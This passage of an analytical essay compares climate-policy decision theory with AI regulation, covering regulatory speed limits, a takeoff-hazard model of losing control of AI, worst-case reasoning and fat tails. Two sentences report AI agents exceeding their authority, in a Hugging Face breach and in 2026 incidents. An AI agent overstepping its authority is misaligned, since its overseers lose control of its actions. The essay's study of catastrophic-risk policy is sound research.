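Research spending fits premise 4, on costs, much better than a pause does. A budget of 1 percent of GDP takes the same share of GDP whether AI turns out to be modest or transformative, whereas the loss from a pause depends on what the delayed systems would have done. Whether the research works is still ambiguous, and that ambiguity bears on premise 3.

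### Waiting to learn and learning by doing

Jones's simple model leaves out learning, although a society can change its mind about AI as evidence arrives. If a decision is irreversible, waiting for evidence can be better than acting now, even when acting now has a positive expected value and the decision-maker is not averse to ambiguity.

Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 10, of which 1 comes in the first year. If it is harmful, full deployment does permanent damage worth 30. Deploying it immediately has an expected value of 2. The value of delaying a year depends on how people learn whether it is safe.

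| | People learn the truth within a year whatever they do | People learn the truth only by using the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Deploy at a tenth of full scale for a year, then decide | 6.7 | 6.7 |

In the first column, waiting gives up one year's benefits but avoids all the damage. In the second, people who wait learn nothing during the year, so they lose its benefits for nothing. A small trial is by far the best option in that case.

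*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume the public learns about a technology's harms at a pace that nobody's decisions affect. According to Jones's summary, they find that under this assumption it can be best to delay adoption if the costs are partly irreversible. The economist Joshua Gans built on their work but assumed that people learn only if they adopt the technology, which weakens the case for delay.

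Researchers can learn some things about AI by waiting and studying existing models for longer. But the July breach of Hugging Face showed how a large group of agents behaves in practice, and developers could hardly have learned that without running one. The benefit of restraint therefore depends partly on how much researchers can still learn from the systems they already have.

The trial in the example works because deploying at a tenth of the scale causes a tenth of the damage. If even a small trial could cause the full damage of 30, as in an abrupt loss of control, it would be worth only 1.3, less than deploying at once. Learning by doing is therefore most useful for harms that grow with use, such as fraud, and least useful for the sudden harms that advocates of precaution fear most.

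Maxmin is poorly suited to learning by doing. If the model set contains one model in which the technology is certainly safe and one in which it is certainly harmful, the worst outcome of the trial is a loss of 3, while never using the technology yields zero. Maxmin therefore rejects the trial, and the policymaker never learns which model is right. In this example, the trial is worthwhile for anyone who gives the harmful model a weight below about 75 percent.

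In climate policy, waiting for evidence means continuing to emit, so the permanence of carbon dioxide is a reason to cut emissions early. Power stations also last a long time, which is a reason not to rush into building the wrong ones. In AI policy, restraint keeps options open as long as a rival does not take the lead. Irreversibility therefore supports precaution in both cases, but in AI it supports delaying only until the evidence arrives, and only if the delay produces evidence.

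### A speed limit for a better-informed firm

A regulator who wants to use such evidence knows less about AI systems than the companies that build them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how to regulate a firm when the regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and the regulator and firm initially agree on the probability that it is good. Over time the firm chooses how far to scale the technology up and can never scale it back. Both parties learn by waiting and by doing, but the firm may see evidence that the regulator does not. The firm also values the technology more than society does, either because it ignores some of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can impose taxes, subsidies, caps or any combination.

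The regulator judges each policy by its worst case, which is how society would fare if the firm's private learning and preferences were the least favourable possible, and picks the policy with the best worst case. That policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and uses that path as a cap. Below the cap it charges no tax. The cap rises at a rate that depends on what the regulator learns, but it never falls, because the technology cannot be scaled back.

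The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control by the regulator, because the firm might have no private information. It then shows that the cap guarantees at least as good a result. If the firm goes up to the cap, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below the cap must have seen bad news or want to keep its options open, and a firm keener than society to proceed would hold back only if doing so were also good for society.

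Suppose a regulator and a firm face a one-off decision about a technology that brings society 10 units of benefit if it is safe and does 30 units of harm if it is not, and the firm counts only half of the harm. The regulator would go ahead if the probability of harm were below 25 percent, but the firm would go ahead up to 40 percent. Whenever the firm would stop, the regulator would also want to stop. Between 25 and 40 percent, the firm would go ahead when the regulator would not, and the cap limits how far it can go.

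A tax of 3.75 would also make this particular firm stop at 25 percent. But if the firm actually counts only a tenth of the harm, it would pay the tax and continue to 48 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The danger is greatest when harm comes in rare disasters, because each year without one makes the firm slightly more confident, enough for it to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator.

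The 2026 paper also proves, assuming a finite number of technology levels, that among the policies with the best guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because a threat would not restrain anyone if the government would abandon it when the time came to carry it out.

The regulator has a single prior probability that the technology is bad, so the model does not apply maxmin to the danger itself. That probability helps determine where the cap goes. In the one-off example, a regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 20 percent allows the technology, and one who thinks it is 30 percent forbids it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that both should use a cap, but their theorem does not show which regulator is right or how strict the cap should be.

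If we added a set of priors to the model, a maxmin regulator would adopt the cap suited to the most pessimistic one. Not using the technology gives a payoff of zero whether it is good or bad, while using it gives a gain if it is good and a loss if it is bad, so the most pessimistic prior is the worst one for every policy. If the set included certainty that the technology is bad, the cap would be zero. Ambiguity can only tighten the cap because the model assumes that stopping AI is never itself dangerous, which is the part of the climate argument most in doubt for AI.

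### Limiting danger and delay together

Koh and Sanguanmoo mostly treat time as a source of information, though they show that their result also holds if people can use the time to make a dangerous technology safe. Gan builds a model around that second benefit, in which extra time is valuable only if it is used for safety research that produces protection.

Gan models a single AI developer during a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The developer divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is

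$$\lambda = \big[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\big]\,e^{-S}$$

Capability $F$ runs from 0 to 1, $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The "state hazard", $h(F)$, is the danger of operating a model of capability $F$ for a month. The "step hazard", $k(F)\dot F$, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model. Gan compares them to the risks of a mountain expedition, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of climbing. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion.

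Slowing down leaves the total step hazard unchanged because capabilities still rise by the same amount, but it increases the total state hazard because more months are spent near each level of capability. A slower pace can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limits that shift compute away from capability research raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. Requiring developers to do research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because the delay comes late, when the newest models are most dangerous.

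An early 12-month pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. The developer waits while its model is fairly safe, and its compute supply keeps growing, so it later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. That benefit could disappear if rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous.

The regulator in this model promises to cap the monthly hazard at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.92 percent in total, and to delay no advance in capability by more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival country would need to catch up. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, and it must keep both promises at every level of productivity it cannot rule out.

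Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Knowledge must therefore reach at least $\ln 57$, or 4.05. At the productivity Gan takes as standard, a developer that put all its compute into safety research would gain 0.236 a month. It has 18 months plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If actual productivity is $a$ times the standard, the promises require

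$$a \ge \frac{4.05}{0.236 \times 30} \approx 0.57$$

No policy can guarantee both promises if productivity might be below 0.57 times the fitted (standard) value. Reaching 0.57 is still not enough, because that threshold is calculated with no compute left for developing AI.

Gan then constructs a policy that does keep both promises when productivity is at least 0.69. For the first year, the developer uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Developing at full speed leaves a 75 percent risk at the fitted productivity, and the risk would be higher at 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether any policy works.

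Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and receive no services for the first 30 months. In the model, compute keeps growing regardless, but a company without customers might struggle to pay for it. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a milder policy reduces the five-year value of services by 4.1 percent and also leaves an 8 percent risk.

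With the cap alone, the hazard could stay at 0.0492 a month for 30 months, which adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, about the same as at full speed. The low figures come from the safety research, which keeps the hazard far below the cap for most of the period.

### Which restraint does well in the worst case

Gan also compares several policies, each adjusted to cause a one-year delay, at different levels of productivity. "Compute floors" reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The "safety pause" moves compute from capability research to safety research for a year. The "risk ceiling" slows development whenever the hazard reaches a cap. The table shows how many percentage points each policy cuts from a 75 percent risk.

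| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | Compute floors | Safety pause | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 |
| 0.25 | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 |

If we treat the four rows as a model set, they all give the same risk without restraint, but with compute floors the remaining risk ranges from 7 to 60 percent. Restraint creates this spread, as it did in Case 2, so the ambiguity premium is negative. Even so, compute floors and the safety pause lower the risk in every row, so a policymaker using maxmin would favour either one as long as it did not cost too much.

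Ambiguity aversion has more effect on which policy is best. With equal weights on the four rows, compute floors reduce the risk by an average of 44.2 points and the safety pause reduces it by 44.0, so a neutral regulator who cared only about risk would narrowly choose the floors. A maxmin regulator would choose the pause, because it reduces risk more when research is least productive. That regulator would reject the risk ceiling, which increases risk in the bottom two rows by keeping developers near dangerous levels of capability for longer.

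The result for the ceiling is fragile because the table assumes that the risk at full speed is 75 percent whatever the productivity. If lower research productivity instead raises the risk at full speed, the risk at half the fitted productivity is 93.5 percent, and the ceiling from Gan's main scenario lowers it to 88.1 percent, with a delay of almost 33 months. Gan's ceiling also follows a simple enforcement rule, and a better-designed one might do better.

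All of these figures rest on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, and are not estimates. The group supplied the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk, the year a rival would need, and a 40 percent risk if outside assessors limit what companies may do. Gan derives the fitted productivity from the 40 percent figure by also assuming that these limits are equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. The productivity thresholds don't depend on the 75 percent figure, since they stay the same if the risk is 5 percent and the cap shrinks in proportion, but they assume that safety knowledge lasts. If half of it becomes obsolete as AI advances, Gan's policy requires a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value.

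Gan also treats the rival as a fixed deadline. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that choose their own speed, and find that a high risk of shared disaster rules out perpetual racing.

### Comparison with climate models

| | Where the numbers come from | What the model set contains | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and colleagues' version of DICE | Published distributions for climate sensitivity, conjectured damages at high temperatures | Twenty distributions for climate sensitivity | Emissions |
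| Jones | Observed value of life, invented growth and risk | Two risk rates, considered separately | Years of AI use |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No numbers, only theorems | Every kind of private learning and a range of preferences, but one prior for the danger | A cap on scale |
| Gan | One group's judgements and illustrative parameters | Every productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Shares of compute |

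The clearest difference is that climate models are easier to calibrate than AI models. Climate economists guess at the damage from extreme warming, but they can check the path from emissions to temperature against measurements. In the AI models, the effect of policy on the danger is a guess as well. Gan's model requires an estimate of how much a month of research reduces the hazard, and Jones's requires an estimate of how much risk a year of AI use adds.

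None of the AI models includes several credible accounts of the danger with no agreed weights, as the climate argument does. Gan's model comes closest, because the regulator has a range of possible values for the productivity of safety research and no probabilities for them. But only that productivity varies, and the danger without safety research is the same across the range. Gan's model also has the problem of the hopeless model. If the regulator cannot rule out a productivity near zero, it cannot guarantee any useful cap on the hazard, so someone has to justify a lower limit on productivity.

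The models count the costs of their policy levers differently. DICE subtracts the cost of cutting emissions from the same economic output that warming reduces, so a single figure covers both. Jones does the same for AI by converting lives into consumption. Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately and does not say how much loss of services is worth accepting to lower the risk. No model in the table treats both AI's benefits and its dangers as ambiguous, although ambiguity about abatement costs was enough to reduce the optimal emissions cut in the climate simulations.

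Better evidence would also affect climate policy and AI policy differently. A narrower range for climate sensitivity would mainly change how large emission cuts should be. In Gan's model, evidence that productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value would make possible a guarantee that is otherwise impossible. Evidence that it is at least equal to the fitted value would reduce the cost from 13 to 4.1 percent of five-year services. Experiments that measure how much particular safety methods reduce dangerous behaviour could therefore be very useful to a regulator, even if they left the probability of a catastrophe as uncertain as before.

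## Arguments over how little knowledge can support worst-case reasoning

Until researchers run such experiments, policymakers will know less about the dangers of AI than about those of warming. Some writers treat that ignorance as a reason for more precaution. Others think it rules out worst-case reasoning, because people can imagine far more catastrophes than anyone can disprove.

Greater ambiguity makes aversion to it matter more, which partly supports more precaution. But wide disagreement between models does not determine which policy an ambiguity-averse person would prefer, and people who cannot say how dangerous AI is usually cannot say how well a pause would work either.

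### Sunstein's conditions

Sunstein defends maximin only when it is impossible or nearly impossible to assign probabilities to the outcomes. He thinks such cases are rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 percent, but he allows that AI may be one.

Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suits a chooser who has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could meet an unacceptable outcome under the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that climate change meets all three conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein objects that maximin is trivial if caution costs almost nothing, and that real climate policy costs a great deal. His own conditions for using maximin compare what caution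 prevents with what it gives up.

| Maximin makes most sense when | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can assign reliable probabilities | Partly true: scientists have a range for climate sensitivity but little evidence on damage at high temperatures | True for extinction |
| The worst outcome without precaution is much worse than the worst outcome with it | True, because lower emissions mean less warming at any climate sensitivity | True only if restraint rules out the worst outcome |
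| The possible gains from the two options do not differ hugely | Mostly true | False if AI would transform medicine and the economy |
| Precaution does not itself cause extreme losses | Probably true | Probably true for safety research, doubtful for a long pause |

The condition about worst outcomes is harder for AI to meet than it looks. A restriction that cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 percent would still leave extinction as the worst outcome, and it would add a burden. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the lower risk wouldn't count in the restriction's favor. To justify the restriction, a policymaker would need a rule that does use them, such as maxmin expected utility.

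Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but he thinks a regulator could reasonably allow it. AI is a harder case because both the gains and the losses could be enormous. Sunstein offers no formula for such cases. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that we may end up taking too many precautions.

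He also observes that earlier writers applied worst-case reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date. They show that thoughtful people can apply Rawls's conditions and reach a conclusion that later looks wrong, though two examples cannot establish how often this happens.

### How much evidence a threat needs

Sunstein describes a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with serious hazards that are up to 90 percent likely. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on the catastrophes and have nothing left for the more likely hazards. Any workable rule therefore needs some way to exclude some threats.

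Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, explains that most versions of the precautionary principle require both a threat of serious damage and a minimum of scientific knowledge. It accepts that AI poses such a threat but doubts that we know enough, because experts disagree strongly about its dangers and benefits.

Expert disagreement is a poor test, though. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a common starting point for the precautionary principle, held that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. If disagreement were enough to disqualify a threat, the principle would not apply to the cases it was meant for. A better test is whether there is evidence for the mechanism that would cause the harm. AI passes a weak version of this test, since agents exceeded their authority in the incidents of 2026.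 A strict version would require a tested model of how such behaviour would lead to a permanent loss of control, which nobody has. Estimates of climate damage at 5°C would also fail the strict version.

The same threshold has to apply to catastrophes that precaution might cause. The philosopher Neil Manson suggested that emission cuts could conceivably lead to a worldwide depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. Few people would give up climate policy because of that scenario, since there is so little evidence for it. The equivalent scenario for AI, in which a careful developer stops and a reckless one takes the lead, is better supported, because rival developers already exist and are close to the frontier. Advocates of restraint who consider loss of control a credible threat should also consider a reckless developer's lead credible.

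### Weitzman's result on extreme outcomes

Weitzman and Nordhaus were the climate economists who argued most about such thresholds. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman proved what he called the "dismal theorem". Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve whose width we have to estimate from limited data. Averaging over all the widths that might be right makes extreme outcomes much more likely than under any single bell curve. The resulting distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases.

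At the same time, an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable the poorer people are. For an outcome $z$ widths below the average, when the width is $s$, the product of these two effects behaves like

$$\frac{e^{\eta z s}}{s^{\,n+k}}$$

Here $\eta$ is risk aversion, $n$ is the number of observations, and $k$ measures prior knowledge. As $s$ increases, the numerator grows exponentially and the denominator only as a power of $s$, so the ratio grows without bound, however much data we have. Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up nearly everything it has in order to protect itself against the worst outcomes.

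Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. He removes it by supposing that civilisation has a large but finite value, $\lambda$, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. If $\eta$ is 2, his equations imply that society would give up a share $w$ of its consumption to remove a probability $p$ of catastrophe, where

$$w = \frac{\lambda p}{1 + \lambda p}$$

For a 0.5 percent risk, $w$ is 33 percent when $\lambda$ is 100, about the value of $\lambda$ that Weitzman uses for a single person's life. It rises to 83 percent when $\lambda$ is 1,000 and 98 percent when $\lambda$ is 10,000. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ for a civilisation, so the analysis supports a large sacrifice but cannot determine its size.

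The shape of the tail matters just as much. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 6°C is 6 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and 2 percent under the thin-tailed one. For 10°C, the figures are 1.4 percent and 0.00007 percent, a ratio of about 20,000. He concludes that economists should be less confident about cost-benefit analysis of climate change, and that policy should lean towards the fat-tailed answer.

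### Whether the result covers AI

In 2009, Weitzman listed other possible sources of catastrophe, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He accepted that each might deserve its own analysis but thought climate change was the most worrying, and he admitted that this view might be little more than intuition.

He defends the intuition with two comparisons. Natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, so we have a prior reason to doubt that modified crops will overrun wild plants. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate that the risk from large asteroids is very low. He thinks we have neither kind of knowledge about the climate, because greenhouse gases may never have risen this fast before.

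He does not say what kind of knowledge would reassure us about computers. By his test, AI is more like the climate than like asteroids, since there are no past cases to count and the experiment has not already happened in nature.

In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) call the probability that autonomous robots take over the world "very, very small" and point out that no such takeover has ever happened. For the climate, they estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that the world's current path leads to more than 6°C of eventual warming. They also cite a precedent from over three million years ago, when carbon dioxide was at today's level and seas were up to 20 metres higher.

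Dismissing robots in 2015 for lack of precedent is hard to reconcile with the 2009 argument, which treated the lack of precedent for climate change as alarming. The two positions are partly compatible, because the geological record shows that carbon dioxide warms the climate but contains no rise in carbon dioxide as fast as the present one. Even so, anyone who accepts the dismal theorem needs a better reason to dismiss AI than that no takeover has happened yet. Wagner and Weitzman cite upper bounds that research teams calculated for the risk from strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might swallow the Earth, but they cite no such bounds for robots.

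### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus argued that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he showed that it implies the world would pay $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. People were actually spending perhaps $4 million a year to find and track dangerous asteroids.

The objection works against the infinite version of the theorem but much less well against the finite one. World output was then about $60 trillion a year, so $10 trillion was a sixth of it. For the formula above to give $10 trillion, $\lambda$ would have to be about 20 billion. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the formula gives about $600,000. The example shows that we cannot let $\lambda$ grow without limit, but it doesn't show whether $\lambda$ should be 100 or 10,000.

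Nordhaus also thought that a climate catastrophe would require several improbable things at once: a very sensitive climate, very high damages, and governments that ignored the danger signs. Weitzman replies that the signs could come too late. By a rough rule, about 70 percent of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after emissions stopped, and about 40 percent after a thousand years. He says "wait and see" would be sensible for a pollutant that cleared quickly. AI has no such inertia, so Nordhaus's point about governments would be stronger for AI if the danger grew visibly, but it would fail if control were lost abruptly.

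Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to read the evidence. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) averaged 22 published distributions for climate sensitivity as if they came from different models. Nordhaus preferred to treat them as repeated observations from one model, which makes extreme values less likely. Weitzman answered that a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6.4°C would still disturb him, even if his own estimate of 5 percent were too high. There are no comparable distributions to combine for AI, so people cannot yet have this argument about it.

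### Pascal's wager with finite stakes

Weitzman's reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it worth trying to believe in God. Rendall's draft for a Cambridge workshop, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), examines whether the usual objections to the wager also defeat the case for climate precaution.

Worst-case reasoning cannot favor one action over another if every action has some chance of leading to an infinitely good or bad outcome. In Pascal's wager, believing in God has infinite expected value because it might lead to heaven. But going out for a hamburger then has infinite expected value too, because a person who does so might still come to believe. There may also be a jealous god who punishes Pascal's believers. Similarly, if a ruined planet were infinitely bad, cutting emissions and increasing them would both be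 infinitely bad in expectation, since either might conceivably lead to ruin.

Rendall replies that the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still count. Higher emissions are much more likely than lower ones to end in disaster, and that settles the direction of policy. He adapts Weitzman's example of house insurance to illustrate this. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000, and another at one in 1,000. Extra cover costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. Someone who thinks the lower estimate is 60 percent likely to be right should still buy the cover, because its expected value is $230. If the lower estimate were certain, the expected value would be only $50.

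Rendall thinks most imaginable catastrophes do not call for action, because we have no more reason to think that acting is riskier than to think that abstaining is. Climate change is different because it has a "well-theorized causal mechanism" and evidence that more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less. He does not set a minimum probability. During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton considered a chance of around three in a million that it would ignite the atmosphere, and Rendall thinks it was reasonable to take that chance into account.

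Advocates of a particular restraint on AI therefore need to show that advanced systems might be dangerous and also give grounds for thinking that the restraint would make the world safer. Those grounds are weak for a pause by one careful company.

### Garfinkel on risks that are hard to analyse

Someone who accepts probabilities and has no special dislike of ambiguity may still worry more about AI than about better-understood threats. Ben Garfinkel's essay *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* explains how. On first hearing about one of the most plausible threats to human survival, a reasonable person might put the chance that it will lead to existential disaster by default at about 10 percent. If so, there is about a 90 percent chance that understanding the threat much better would make the person less worried.

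Climate researchers can use tested models and records of past temperature changes to understand climate risk. But people who study misaligned AI rely on abstract arguments, rough analogies, and observations of systems that may be quite unlike later ones. Their worry stays near its starting level because they never get the clearer understanding that would probably lower it.

Garfinkel compares the two risks to slot machines. Each machine has a 10 percent chance of always paying and otherwise never pays. Players cannot see the payouts, but the first machine has a model number, so they can call the manufacturer. They will most likely learn that it never pays. If they do, they should be more optimistic about the second machine, which has no markings and which they still give a 10 percent chance of paying, even though the two looked equally good at the start.

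Someone who expects to become less worried need not worry less now, because an improbable rise to certainty balances the probable fall to zero. The average of the possible later credences is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, the same as the present one. Garfinkel therefore concludes that greater worry about AI can be rational even if better-informed people will probably look back on it as excessive.

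A commenter on the essay challenged Garfinkel's starting credence of 10 percent. The commenter wrote that many threats provoke an initial "maybe", but about 99 percent of them later seem implausible. If credence falls to 1 percent for those and rises to 100 percent for the rest, the starting credence should be no more than $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 1$, or about 2 percent. Garfinkel replied that his number was "a bit arbitrary" and applied only to the most plausible threats. He would start below 1 percent for a threat like the collapse of honeybee populations. Another commenter thought that 50 percent might not be unreasonable for a technology more powerful than humans.

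These starting points differ by a factor of 25, and if Garfinkel is right about the evidence, further study will not narrow the gap soon. The difference matters for policy because a precaution can be worthwhile at 10 percent but not at 2 percent. His argument explains why someone who starts at 10 percent may reasonably stay there, but it gives no reason for someone who starts at 2 percent to change their estimate.

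The argument also requires a short list of threats. Another commenter pointed out that if the list were unlimited, we would eventually find a threat that was both real and easy to verify, and could concentrate on that. Garfinkel agrees and suggests that only a handful of risks qualify, including nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI. He therefore needs a threshold of plausibility too, although he applies it when choosing the list rather than when choosing a policy.

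### Counting the same ignorance twice

A policymaker might accept Garfinkel's 10 percent and then add ambiguity aversion. In the slot-machine version, the 10 percent is an average over one model in which catastrophe is impossible and another in which it is certain. Suppose a catastrophe lowers utility from 100 to 25 and $\varphi$ is the square root. The slope of $\varphi$ at 25 is twice its slope at 100, so the adjusted weight on the catastrophic model is

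$$\frac{0.1 \times 2}{0.1 \times 2 + 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

The policymaker now gives catastrophe a weight of 18 percent. The credence is the average of the models' probabilities, and ambiguity aversion responds to how far those probabilities differ, so using both is not in itself double counting. If long records showed that one in ten such technologies ended in disaster, every credible model would put the probability at 10 percent, and ambiguity aversion would not change the weight.

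Ambiguity aversion counts ignorance twice if the credence already includes a margin for it. Suppose someone's honest average is 2 percent, but they say 10 percent to be safe. Ambiguity aversion would raise the 2 percent to about 4, but it raises the 10 percent to 18. First impressions of a frightening idea could easily include such a margin, and so could AI researchers' survey answers. A government that takes its probabilities from surveys and then applies ambiguity aversion cannot tell whether respondents have already raised their answers to be safe.

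Weitzman suggests that ambiguity aversion may be an unnecessary assumption for open-ended catastrophes. In his theorem, ignorance about the width of the probability distribution already fattens its tail, and expected utility is then enough to justify strong precaution. When expected utility alone supports giving up 83 percent of consumption, ambiguity aversion can add at most 17 percentage points.

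### The dispute over rationality

Many Bayesians, who hold that a rational person assigns a probability to every event, would object to the adjustment even if the 10 percent were a sincere estimate. The economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every possible event. On this view, a 10 percent credence based on guesswork should guide action in the same way as a 10 percent frequency from long records.

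Ellsberg's urn shows how maxmin, which ranks bets by their worst-case chance of winning, can lead someone to avoid information. A third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone who follows maxmin prefers bet D, on black or yellow, to bet C, on red or yellow. Suppose they will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow before they choose. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, red's chance is at least one third under every possible mix, while black's could be zero, so they switch to bet C. Because the information leads them to the bet they ranked lower beforehand, they would rather not have it. That would be a serious fault in an AI regulator, who badly needs better evidence.

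The person can avoid the reversal by committing to bet D in advance, but then has to keep a bet on black that they no longer like. An expected utility maximiser never faces this choice and never has a reason to refuse free information.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that consistency is only part of rationality. Heal and Millner cite Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Andrew Postlewaite, who argue that a Bayesian asked whether the American president six years from now will be a Democrat must give a single number, such as 62.4 or 53.7 percent, and cannot answer "I'm not so sure". Heal and Millner think we should judge axioms by the decisions they recommend as well as by their abstract appeal. Sunstein adds that his two Labradors also reveal subjective probabilities when they avoid cars and strangers, but a probability inferred from a choice is not necessarily a good basis for action.

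Refusing to rely on a single probability does not by itself lead to precaution. The economist Truman Bewley proposed ranking one option above another only if it does better under every model being considered. If a policy did better than the alternative under 999 of 1,000 models but not under the last, his rule would not rank the two. For AI, the rule would rarely recommend either restraint or haste.

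Adding a precaution to the earlier example that halves the risk under the catastrophic model shows how much depends on this dispute. At a 10 percent credence in that model, an expected utility maximiser would give up as much as 3.75 units of utility for the precaution, and an ambiguity-averse policymaker with the square-root curve would give up about 5.6. At a 2 percent credence, the maximiser would give up only 0.75. The choice of starting credence therefore matters more than the choice between expected utility and mild ambiguity aversion. Maxmin, however, would justify giving up as much as 37.5 units at either credence.
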